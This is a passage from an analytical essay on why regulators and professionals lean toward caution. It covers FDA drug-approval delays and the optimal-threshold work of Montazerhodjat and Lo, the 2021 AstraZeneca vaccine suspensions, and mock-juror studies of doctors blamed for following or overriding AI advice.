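In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's cost. According to Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, Peltzman put the cost to consumers at $350–450 million and the benefit at only $100 million. The number of innovative drugs that the FDA approved had fallen from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s, and Peltzman blamed the law for the whole decline. Gieringer, himself a critic of the FDA, thinks this overstates the law's effect. The decline began some months before the law took effect, and other countries had a similar one. Companies may also have become more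 careful of their own accord after thalidomide. In addition, Peltzman measured a drug's benefit by what people spent on it, although worthless medicines have often sold very well. A later study by Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, still found that regulation had cut the rate of new drugs by 60%.

Comparisons with Britain give the critics better evidence because they show what happened where drugs were sold earlier, just as thalidomide's harm abroad showed that Kelsey had been right to withhold approval. Of the 204 new drugs introduced in the United States between 1977 and 1987, 114 had already been on sale in Britain, for an average of more than five years. Britain withdrew only slightly more drugs for safety reasons than the United States did. The researchers concluded that the delay had protected Americans from little harm.

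The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants somebody to publish an estimate of the deaths during the review whenever the FDA approves an important drug. Its example is misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers caused by aspirin and similar painkillers. Such ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year, and the drug was reported to be 94% effective. The institute calculates that between 8,000 and 15,000 people died because the review took nine and a half months. This assumes that every patient at risk would have taken the drug from the first day, and the institute admits that the figure is inexact. Even a much lower figure would let the public weigh the deaths from delay against the drug's side effects. In the approval rule, publishing it would raise r, the chance that a mistaken rejection comes to light.

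### Commissioner Schmidt's complaint

Alexander Schmidt ran the FDA from 1973 to 1976, when frequent congressional hearings "buffeted" the agency, according to the FDA's *Alexander Schmidt*. In 1974 he complained that he could not find a single case in the FDA's history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. "The message to FDA staff could not be clearer," he said. They could expect an investigation only if they settled a controversy by approving the drug.

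Schmidt had a motive for saying this, because he was defending his agency against those hearings. Congress also paid attention to the other side. In August 1974 Schmidt testified to two Senate subcommittees chaired by Edward Kennedy, who had also summoned ten current FDA employees and one former employee. Kennedy's opening statement, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974), mentioned both critics who thought the FDA's "go slow policies" were depriving Americans of treatments available abroad and critics who thought the agency was too lax. Five years later, Congress held hearings on drug approval delays, and the FDA set up a faster route for important drugs. Gieringer reports that this and later reforms cut approval times for such drugs by as much as 40%, to an average of 19 months.

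The arthritis drug Oraflex was one of those approved quickly. It proved toxic to 61 British and 11 American patients, and the manufacturer had to withdraw it in 1982. Critics called for stricter regulation, but some patients said that nothing else had helped them as much.

### How strict should the test be?

Regulators can have a reason to be too cautious without being so. Finding out whether they are requires estimating the harm from wrongly approving a drug and from wrongly rejecting one, then working out how strict the approval test should be. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, did this for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a journal version under the same title.

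Suppose a company gives a new drug to one group of patients and a placebo to another group of the same size. Statisticians summarise the difference between the groups as a score. If the drug is useless, the score will be 0 on average, though chance will push it up or down. If the drug works, the average score is a higher number, d, which increases with the size of the trial. The regulator approves any drug that scores above a pass mark, usually 1.96, which a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of beating.

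The calculation has five steps.

1. Estimate the harm to each patient from a mistaken rejection. Montazerhodjat and Lo use the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They add the deaths it causes to the years of disability, weighted by how bad the disability is, and divide by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, largely because doctors can treat prostate cancer.
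2. Estimate the harm to each patient from a mistaken approval, meaning that the patient takes a useless drug with side effects. The same method, applied to the harm that medical treatment does in the United States, gives 0.07 for every disease.
3. Multiply both by the number of patients with the disease, and assume that the drug is as likely to work as not.
4. Add the harm done by the trial itself. Some participants take a useless drug, and if the drug works, a larger trial makes everybody else wait longer for it.
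5. Find the trial size and pass mark that make the total expected harm as small as possible.

For a given trial, the best pass mark is

d/2 − ln(R)/d

where R is the harm per patient from a mistaken rejection divided by the harm from a mistaken approval. If the two are equally bad, R is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the pass mark lies halfway between the average score of a useless drug and that of a working one. For pancreatic cancer, R is about 10 (0.71 ÷ 0.07) and d is 2.83, so the pass mark is 1.42 − 0.82, or about 0.6. For prostate cancer, R is about 0.7 and d is 4.34, which gives 2.17 + 0.08, or about 2.25.

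| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the disease | 22,670 | 3,709,700 |
| Patients in each group of the trial | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Best pass mark (the usual one is 1.96) | 0.59 | 2.25 |
| Chance of approving a useless drug | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Chance of approving a working drug | 98.8% | 98.2% |

On these figures, the usual test is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo conclude that calling the FDA too cautious or too bold makes no sense without specifying the disease.

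But the result for prostate cancer depends heavily on the size of the trial. A large trial separates working drugs from useless ones so well that the regulator can be strict without rejecting many working drugs. For a more conventional trial, with 1,345 patients in each group and a 90% chance of detecting a working drug, the same formula gives a pass mark of about 1.72, which would let through 4% of useless drugs. In trials of that size, the usual test is too strict even for prostate cancer.

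The formula can also be solved for the value of R that makes 1.96 the right pass mark. For the conventional trial, that value is about a third, which means a mistaken approval would have to harm each patient about three times as much as a mistaken rejection. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimate that a mistaken approval is 1.4 times as harmful as a mistaken rejection for prostate cancer and a tenth as harmful for pancreatic cancer. By these estimates, the usual test gives mistaken approvals about twice their proper weight for prostate cancer and about 30 times their proper weight for pancreatic cancer.

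A factor of two would fit the λ of the reluctant parents in the flu experiments, but probably only by coincidence, because officials did not arrive at the 2.5% standard by weighing lives. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace it to other industries, particularly manufacturing, where a mistaken rejection means throwing away a good product. Regulators may have kept it out of caution, or merely because everyone else used it.

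The assumption that half of all drugs work is generous, too. If only one in ten did, the formula would let through about 8% of useless drugs in the same pancreatic cancer trial, instead of 28%. The usual 2.5% would be right only if about one drug in 50 worked. If 60% of drugs worked, Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula would let through 51% of useless ones.

Companies would also respond to an easier test by testing many more useless drugs. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) conservatively puts the cost of the final trials at $50 million. With a 0.5% chance of approval, a company could expect to profit from testing a drug it knew to be useless only if approval were worth more than $10 billion. With a 27.9% chance, approval would need to be worth only about $180 million, or some $8,000 for each American with pancreatic cancer. The chance that a candidate worked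 would then fall well below a half. This is a worst case, because it assumes that a useless drug earns as much as a good one once approved. Both that paper and *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), which assumes trials costing $200 million, still find a case for an easier test where a drug would earn little.

The FDA already accepts a greater risk that a drug will fail when patients are seriously ill and have run out of treatments, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. The factor of 30 describes the textbook test, so it must overstate how strict the agency is with drugs for pancreatic cancer.

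### When the people waiting can be seen

The AIDS protest of 1988 was the kind of pressure Schmidt had found missing. The FDA had already approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 107 days, when the average review took more than two years. The Competitive Enterprise Institute credits the later reforms to "gay political power" and thinks patients with other diseases, who are less organised, would have got much less.

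Patients' families have applied the same pressure since. *Congressional Hearings Focus on Compassionate Use, FDA Issues* (Brennan, 2016) describes a Senate hearing at which the mother of a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, called on the FDA to approve an experimental drug. The FDA approved it later that year over the objections of some of its reviewers. In this case pity for the visible child favoured approval, because he was waiting for a drug.

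Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has a broader explanation of such cases. He argues that the FDA protects its reputation with several audiences. A drug disaster damages the trust of doctors and the public, but a delay that patients and reporters notice also hurts the agency. Carpenter has found that reviews go faster for diseases with wealthier patient organisations and more press coverage. If so, officials fear whichever mistake people will hear about, and for an obscure disease with no patient organisation, that is still usually a mistaken approval.

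Deadlines have made delay visible even when no patients are protesting. According to *Regulatory Concerns Fuel Hunger in Congress for FDA Reform* (2008), public anger over the slow approval of HIV drugs led to the reform of the 1990s, under which companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviewers and the agency commits to deciding within a set time. A reviewer who delays an application now misses a deadline that the company knows about. Even *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* accepts that the fees reduced mistaken rejections without adding mistaken approvals. The FDA has withdrawn more drugs since then, but only because it has approved more, and the proportion withdrawn has not risen.

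Carpenter is more critical of the deadlines. He and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to need serious safety warnings later or to be taken off the market. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes the FDA as under attack from people who thought drug companies had too much influence over it and from patients and investors who thought it was too slow.

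The FDA eventually approves around nine in ten of the applications it receives, but this doesn't rule out a reluctance to approve, because companies abandon most drugs before applying and a strict test encourages them to submit only the strongest. In *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and a co-author predict that when trials are short, mistaken approvals will be more common among large companies, which can test drugs cheaply, and mistaken rejections among small ones. When trials are long, the pattern reverses. A count of the FDA's mistakes therefore partly reflects the companies' behavior. Because most applications are approved, a reviewer who refuses a finished application is making the unusual choice, and the regret experiments suggest that she would feel worse about a mistaken refusal than a mistaken approval.

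Critics have looked for bias in the disputed cases instead. *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), a report by the campaign group Taxpayers Protection Alliance, says that when the FDA and its scientific advisers disagree, the drug is far more likely to be refused than approved. This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because an unbiased FDA would produce the same pattern if advisers recommended most drugs. If they recommended 80 drugs in 100 and the FDA overruled them one time in ten in either direction, it would refuse 8 drugs they had recommended and approve 2 they had not.

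In the most famous of these disagreements, however, the FDA was less cautious than its outside advisers. In June 2021 it approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, although they had strongly opposed it. According to a congressional report summarised in *Pharmaceutical Executive*'s "FDA Interactions with Industry Under the Microscope", FDA staff had helped Biogen to revise its trials, and the agency chose a faster approval route despite doubtful evidence that the drug worked and opposition from some of its own units. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year. The approval counts against the idea that the FDA is always cautious, but the investigation fits Schmidt's complaint, because Congress was examining a decision to approve.

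In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress also attacked refusals. At a House subcommittee hearing in July 2026, DeGette (2026), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, accused the FDA of refusing even to review an mRNA flu vaccine until it was forced to change course, and of contradicting its own earlier guidance by demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease. DeGette, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, blamed both on Marty Makary, the Trump administration's FDA commissioner, who had left by then. In April, Rep. Auchincloss's office (2026) had instead complained about speed, after the agency put three psychedelic drugs on a fast track, including one it had refused in 2024. Auchincloss said the scheme favoured companies with political connections.

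These are partisan accusations, but they show a pressure that the simple story leaves out. A commissioner can displease the people who appointed him by approving a drug they dislike or by refusing one they want. In the approval rule, b and c therefore depend on who is in power, and the personal term can favour approving one product and refusing another in the same month.

### Why stop a vaccine?

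By mid-March 2021, about 5 million people in the European Union had received the AstraZeneca vaccine, and doctors had reported a few dozen cases of blood clots soon afterwards. On 15 March several countries suspended it. Burger and Blamont of Reuters counted at least 13 EU members that had stopped using it, including Germany, France and Italy.

Most of those clots were not evidence against the vaccine. In *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19*, Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) cite a French rate of 1,800 cases of deep vein thrombosis per million people a year. At that rate, 5 million people would have about 345 cases in any two weeks, even without the vaccine.

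A few of the cases combined clots in unusual places with a shortage of platelets, which help blood to clot. On 18 March, *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), from the EU's drug regulator, the European Medicines Agency, reported 7 cases of clots in multiple blood vessels and 18 of clots in the veins that drain the brain, among around 20 million people vaccinated in Britain and the European Economic Area. The agency concluded that the vaccine did not raise the overall risk of clots, that its benefits outweighed its risks, and that a link with the rare cases was possible but not proven. According to RAPS's *EMA judges AstraZeneca vaccine safe*, these cases had turned up more often than expected, so officials had reason to worry about them.

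The European Medicines Agency (2021) returned to the question on 7 April, having reviewed 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million people. That is roughly one reported death for every 1.4 million people vaccinated. The agency found a possible link and again concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Faranda and colleagues estimated the harm from the suspensions with a model in which people start out susceptible to COVID-19, then become exposed, infected and finally immune. They assumed that each country gave 100,000 doses a day, that the vaccine prevented 59% of infections and that 1.5% of infected people died, and ran the model 1,000 times with and without a pause. For the clots, they assumed a deliberately pessimistic rate of six cases per million doses, all of them fatal. That is 0.6 deaths for each day of vaccination, which gives the last column of the table.

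| Length of pause | Extra COVID-19 deaths, Italy | Extra COVID-19 deaths, France | Clot deaths avoided or postponed in each country, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 260 | 130 | 2 |
| 7 days | 790 | 160 | 4 |
| 14 days | 1,700 | 430 | 8 |

France and Italy resumed on 19 March, so the first row is the closest to what happened. The model crudely treats every dose as AstraZeneca's, and Faranda and colleagues call their results order-of-magnitude estimates. Giving twice as many doses for a while after the pause would have roughly halved the deaths. But even if the true figure for France was a tenth of the estimate, the pause caused 13 deaths and avoided or postponed 2. A three-day pause there would have saved lives on balance only if the vaccine killed about one in every 2,300 people who received it, and it had not done so among the 20 million people already vaccinated with it.

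### Stopping is also an act

At least 13 countries suspended the vaccinations, which would have continued if health ministers had done nothing. A pure preference for inaction predicts that the vaccinations would continue, and so does status quo bias, since vaccinating was the established policy. A λ above 1, which made the approver in the earlier example leave a harmful drug on sale, also predicts this.

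Counting every injection as a new act would reconcile the suspensions with a preference for inaction, since a minister who suspends a vaccine would be choosing to stop acting. But it would also make continuing any programme an act and interrupting it an omission, so the theory could explain whatever the ministers did.

Fear of causing traceable harm explains the suspensions better. A clot that follows an injection can be linked to a particular patient, date, batch number and nurse. Faranda and colleagues mention that Italian prosecutors were investigating health workers for manslaughter after people they had vaccinated died. Someone who caught COVID-19 in April because of a missed appointment in March could never prove it, and most of the people who died because of the pause would have caught the virus from someone else who had missed a dose. In the approval rule, q was high and r was close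 to zero, and it hardly mattered which choice required an act.

The size of the imbalance supports the same conclusion. If the French government had weighed only the deaths in the table, it would have needed a λ of about 70 to prefer the pause, compared with 2 for reluctant parents in the flu experiments. Ministers didn't have the table and may have feared that doctors had missed many cases. Dislike of an uncertain risk may also have contributed, as it did for the judges who chose the older scanning agent. But a large personal term seems likely.

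Official advice did not protect ministers enough from blame. The WHO and Britain's regulator both urged countries to continue, and the regulator put the rare clots at less than one per million people vaccinated, according to CIDRAP's *European regulators say AstraZeneca vaccine safe, but can't rule out rare events*. But a minister who follows the WHO still has to answer to voters alone, whereas parents who follow medical advice can point to the doctor. Once several neighbouring countries had stopped, a minister who went on vaccinating would also have stood out, and would have had a hard question to answer if somebody died the next day.

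There is still a moral case for stopping, at least for some patients. The table counts deaths among everyone the vaccine would have protected, including people who would have caught the virus from the unvaccinated. A healthy woman of 25 had little to fear from COVID-19, so she was accepting a small risk of a clot largely to protect older people. In March the European Medicines Agency said some concerns remained about younger patients. Quinn, who held that a person's body does not belong to the community, would have wanted her properly informed and free to refuse. A country can meet both conditions without stopping the vaccination of pensioners, whom the virus was far more likely to kill. Several governments did later restrict the vaccine to older people.

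### Can a pause protect trust?

Defenders of the suspensions can argue that a regulator who visibly takes a warning seriously will keep the public's trust, and that more people will then agree to be vaccinated. France's three-day pause meant about 300,000 missed doses. To make up for them, it would have had to persuade only an extra 300,000 people, less than 0.5% of the population, to accept a vaccine equally soon.

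An equally small loss of trust would double the damage. Faranda and colleagues cite a report that confidence in the vaccines had dropped noticeably in the large countries, and therefore think that their own figures may be too low. The drop doesn't prove that the suspensions reduced trust, since news of the clots would have frightened people even if no government had stopped vaccinating. But a suspension also gives people the impression that the danger is serious enough to stop for, and regulators who declare the vaccine safe three days later have to undo that impression.

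The officials could also have shown that they took the clots seriously without stopping vaccinations. The European Medicines Agency's review did not depend on a pause, because it used reports from people already vaccinated, including those in Britain. The agency then recommended more information for doctors and the public, which governments could have given out while vaccinating. A pause would have been easier to defend if the officials had announced beforehand how many rare cases would trigger one. The agency said in March that rare or serious incidents were inevitable when millions of people were being vaccinated, according to Health Policy Watch. If ministers had published an expected number before the campaign began, they could have compared the first 25 cases with it and continued vaccinating according to a plan, without ignoring a warning.

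## Doctors blamed for following or overriding an AI

In 2019 three legal scholars warned that malpractice law, which favours normal medical practice, could discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from it. Researchers have since asked ordinary people to act as jurors in imaginary lawsuits, and they have mostly been harder on doctors who overrode an AI than on those who followed one.

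### A dose of chemotherapy

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a 2020 test of the scholars' warning on a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. In the study's story, a hospital routinely uses a program called Oncology-AI to recommend drug doses. For a woman with ovarian cancer, it recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms her.

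Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A high rating suggests that the participant would not hold the doctor liable. About a third of those who finished the survey failed questions checking that they had understood the story. Excluding them left 1,356 people, but including them gave similar results.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included German doctors because German courts appoint medical experts and rely heavily on them, whereas an American jury chooses between experts hired by the two sides. The table gives the average ratings.

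| AI recommends | Doctor | Patient gets | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | accepts | standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Unusual dose | accepts | unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose | rejects | standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose | rejects | unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

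In the 2020 figures, following the AI added 1.22 points to the doctor's rating whichever dose the patient got (5.77 against 4.55 for the standard dose, and 5.09 against 3.87 for the nonstandard dose). Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points whether or not the doctor had followed the AI. Participants therefore gave the AI's advice almost twice as much weight as normal practice.

Accepting the advice protects a doctor most clearly when the AI recommends the standard dose, because she can then follow both the AI and normal practice. When it recommends an unusual dose, she has to depart from one of them. Even then, the 2020 participants slightly preferred her to accept the advice, but in the three later samples the difference was too small to matter. Choosing the standard dose instead did not protect her, contrary to what the legal scholars had expected.

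The effects were much smaller in the second American sample, where following the AI added 0.42 points and giving the standard dose added 0.29. The two samples probably differed in some way besides their opinion of AI, because people in the second also cared less about normal practice. People may also have become less impressed by AI between 2020 and 2023. All three original researchers worked on the repeat, so it isn't an independent check. German doctors were the most lenient judges and thought it just as reasonable to accept the unusual dose as the standard one.

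The stories also differ in whether the AI turns out to be right. Its advice looks bad if a patient suffers after her doctor follows it, but good if she suffers after he overrides it. Participants may have blamed doctors for ignoring advice that seemed good in hindsight, although the doctors could not have known the outcome. Real lawsuits would be biased in the same way, because a patient who recovers after her doctor overrides an AI has no reason to sue.

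### The bleed that the AI found

Radiologists, who interpret medical scans, already use AI widely. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published a study of mock lawsuits against radiologists in *NEJM AI*. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged two imaginary cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

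The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used an AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether the jurors learned how often the AI made mistakes. These are some of the results for the brain bleed.

| What the jurors heard | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| The AI also found no bleed, and jurors learned how often scans it clears are in fact abnormal | about 33% |
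| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

When a radiologist missed a bleed, jurors sided against her a little less often if an AI had missed it too, and much more often if the AI had found it, than if she had used no AI. If the AI had found more than about a quarter of the bleeds she missed after seeing its results, jurors would on average side against her more often than if she had worked without it. She would presumably miss fewer bleeds with the AI, so she could still face fewer lawsuits.

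Bernstein thinks that many people expect AI to get everything right, and that jurors sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. If so, the penalty for overriding an AI depends partly on whether jurors learn the AI's error rate.

A radiologist can also reduce the penalty by reading the scan before she sees the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up in which 282 mock jurors considered the same brain bleed, which the AI had found and the radiologist had missed. When she looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care. When she had also read it before seeing the AI's result, 53% did, although she missed the bleed both times. The extra reading didn't help the patient, so the jurors were giving her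 credit for a careful procedure. The trade publication AJMC (2026) points out that the study can't predict the outcome of real cases, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

An approver could copy this procedure by writing down her own view of a plan before she opens the AI's recommendation. The note would later show that she had thought about the plan herself, though it might also commit her to defending her initial view.

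### When the recommendation is on file

A radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning is rejecting a proposal to investigate. The warning on the patient's file raises r, the chance in the approval rule that a mistaken rejection comes to light, because anyone who looks into the case will see that the AI had given her the right answer. The jurors' reactions suggest that the warning also raises c, the penalty for that mistake.

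Suppose the forklift depot buys a planning system, which recommends the new route and records the recommendation. If the manager refuses and a truck then hits a packer at the old crossing, the investigators will find that record. Suppose this raises r from 0.01 to 0.05, the same as the chance of tracing an accident on the new route to her, and c rises from 100 to 130, roughly in proportion to the rise from 56% to nearly 75% among the mock jurors. The personal term falls from 4 to 0.05 × 100 − 0.05 × 130, or −1.5. She approves the new route, but she would also approve one that prevented 9 days of injury and caused 10.

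If the system had recommended against the route, the record of its advice would have made approving riskier for her and refusing safer. Such a record therefore pushes the approver towards whatever the AI recommended, so it encourages approval only if the AI favours the plan. The planning system in this example favours the plan, as a system that drafts plans usually would, but a system that criticises plans might not.

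The most direct test of the effect of keeping such a record was small. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and said which patients needed a follow-up scan. On the last three occasions they saw results that they believed came from an AI, though the researchers had made them up. Twelve of the results were wrong. Eight marked a healthy patient as abnormal and four marked a patient with lung cancer as normal. In one session the researchers said that they would keep the AI's results on file, and in another that they would delete them.

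When the AI wrongly called a healthy patient abnormal, the radiologists asked for an unnecessary scan 86.0% of the time if they thought the AI's result would stay on file and 80.5% if they thought it would not. That difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two readings out of 40. When the AI wrongly called a patient with cancer normal, they missed the cancer 33.0% of the time if they thought its result would stay on file and 26.7% if they thought it would not, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers analysed only five of the six radiologists, because the sixth partly saw through the experiment.

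The advice mattered far more than the record. Without AI, the same radiologists had asked for unnecessary scans for 51.4% of these healthy patients and had missed only 2.7% of these cancers. But nobody could sue them over an experiment, so a permanent record might matter more in a hospital. Grayson Baird, who worked on all of these radiology studies, told Penn State that radiologists have strong reasons to go along with an AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." This leads to extra scans and anxiety for patients.

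Real bail decisions provide better evidence. If a judge releases a defendant without bail and the defendant commits another crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody is likely to notice if the judge sets a bail that a harmless defendant cannot pay. Judges deciding whether to release a defendant are thus in much the same position as regulators deciding whether to approve a drug.

Judges in Kentucky could already see a computed risk level for each defendant. From June 2011, the state also recommended that they not require money bail from defendants whose risk was low or moderate. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the state made no recommendation before or after the change. The recommendations made judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright had to account for judges who had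 previously ignored the risk levels, because the new policy required them to consider these. But judges also became more lenient, by about 15 percentage points, towards people with minor charges and no risk factors, for whom the risk level added no new information.

Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant reoffends, whoever designed the recommendation takes some of the blame. In the approval rule, this lowers b, which measures how bad causing harm is for the approver. If the depot manager's own b fell from 100 to 60 because the planning system had recommended the route, her personal term would fall from 4 to 2 and she would approve it, even if her refusals remained just as hard to trace. Another possible explanation is that the judges simply treated the recommendation as an instruction from the state.

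### Who answers for the AI's mistakes

Jurors blame a doctor less for following an AI than for overriding it, but the person in charge may still take much of the blame when an AI is wrong. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people hold a human more responsible for a machine's mistake if the machine has a manual mode that would in theory have let the human take control. This was true even when the human had no time or ability to use it, as in some self-driving car crashes. Observers saw the human as more of a cause of the mistake and could more easily imagine the human stepping in. People still wanted machines to have a manual mode, even where it cost more and the automatic mode was more efficient.

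An approval button is a kind of manual mode, because it leaves the final decision to a person. A manager who has to approve two hundred AI-generated plans in a morning can't examine them all, and developers who supervise coding agents can face a similar problem. But after an accident, it will be easy to imagine the manager rejecting the plan.

People also assign more responsibility to a human who works with an AI than to one who works with another human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told participants about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake in handling loans, without saying which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the human employee or, in some versions, for themselves.

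In the first of four experiments, 302 people imagined that an audit had blamed their own team for discriminating against applicants. They gave themselves an average of 48 points when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was a colleague. The other three experiments, with 602, 296 and 601 people, found larger gaps of 9 to 14 points. The size of the harm made no reliable difference, with similar results for falsifying clients' finances and misnumbering their files.

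Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as having little freedom to act differently, and so blame the human who could have questioned it. In their second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. They didn't preregister the studies, and all four were about bank loans, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

These findings are compatible with the juror studies because they make different comparisons. A doctor could be blamed more for a mistake made with an AI than for one made with a colleague, and still be blamed less for following the AI than for overriding it. For an approver, the AI's recommendation therefore probably lowers b less than the same recommendation from a trusted colleague would.

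A human overseer's feelings may not match what others think. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. The drone ran into trouble ten times, and each time the overseer had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The last time, every action led to a crash.

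Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everybody else. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with four or six. Participants with a single option also made the best decisions on the earlier occasions, because the AI always left the right action available. Participants could have rejected all the actions at any point but did so less than 2% of the time, probably because rejecting them would not have saved the drone.

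An approver who sees a single AI-generated plan and can say only yes or no resembles the person with one available action, though saying no often leaves the approver with a tolerable outcome. If she feels that the AI has made the decision, she may expect little regret and check the plan less carefully. Arnestad and colleagues' results suggest that other people would blame her anyway, since she could have refused. She would then be approving too readily because she underestimated the blame.

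### Regret over an AI's advice

Regret can still be a reason not to follow an AI's plan, particularly where few people use AI. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in Britain to imagine starting a job at a consulting firm. The new employee has to write a market report and can get help from a senior analyst or an AI tool such as ChatGPT. The employee sees which one colleagues usually use, chooses one, and finds that the client dislikes the report. Participants then rated the employee's regret from 1 to 5.

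| What others at the firm usually do | Average regret after using AI | Average regret after asking the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a senior analyst | 4.32 | 3.19 |
| Use an AI tool | 3.90 | 3.25 |

The norm affected regret, as it did for the traders in Feldman and Albarracín's experiments. But even where everybody used AI, participants regretted using it more than asking the analyst, though the gap shrank from 1.13 points to 0.65. An earlier study by Bogard and Shu had found a full reversal, with people regretting the AI less once it was the norm. Whether the employee had copied the boss or colleagues made no reliable difference.

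Blame may explain some of what remains. Participants blamed technology less than they blamed people, so an employee who had asked the analyst could share the fault with them, while one who had used ChatGPT bore most of it, as did the bank employees whose partner was an AI.

Another experiment found no such difference. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska (2026) gave 212 people stories about buying airline tickets, a winter jacket and shares. In each story, the participant followed or rejected advice from an algorithm or a human expert, and things went badly. Regret was no higher overall when the advice came from the algorithm, and people who followed its bad advice did not regret it reliably more than people who followed the expert's bad advice. Participants were far more willing to use an adviser again after rejecting its good advice than after following its bad advice.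 But the adviser had been right in the first case, so this is weak evidence about whether following or rejecting advice feels worse in itself.

The scale Stachowicz and Idzikowska used to measure regret was not very reliable, which weakens their null result. But their stories are closer to what an approver does than the consulting story is. The consultant chooses whom to ask, whereas an approver usually receives the AI's plan and decides whether to accept it. Both experiments measured regret after a bad result that participants only imagined, and in the consulting story participants hadn't made the choice themselves. Neither shows how much regret an approver would expect before deciding, or whether that expectation would change her answer.

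### Mock jurors and real courts

Real trials could turn out differently from these imaginary ones. A mock juror reads a short story alone, while a real jury hears experts from both sides argue about the AI and then discusses the case. Every story also starts with a harmed patient, but a doctor who overrides an AI because she is confident it's wrong makes harm less likely. If jurors found against 75% of doctors who harmed a patient after overriding an AI and 50% of those who did so after following one, overriding would still lower a doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit whenever it made harm more than a third less likely.

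There is little real-world evidence to check these studies against. Tacconelli and colleagues say that there have not yet been enough negligence cases involving medical AI, and Penn State points out that most malpractice disputes end in private settlements, while those that go to court take years. Jurors still matter in settlements because each side negotiates according to what it thinks a jury would do. The closest thing to real evidence comes from Kentucky's bail judges, who were making actual decisions but weren't on trial for them.

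An approver's decision depends on the blame she expects, whether or not a court would agree. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about legal trouble if they disagreed with an AI's recommendation, but one psychiatrist thought that a doctor who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died. Doctors who expect blame either way have no clear reason to favour one answer. That may change as the juror studies become better known. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (November 2026) reported researchers' finding that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

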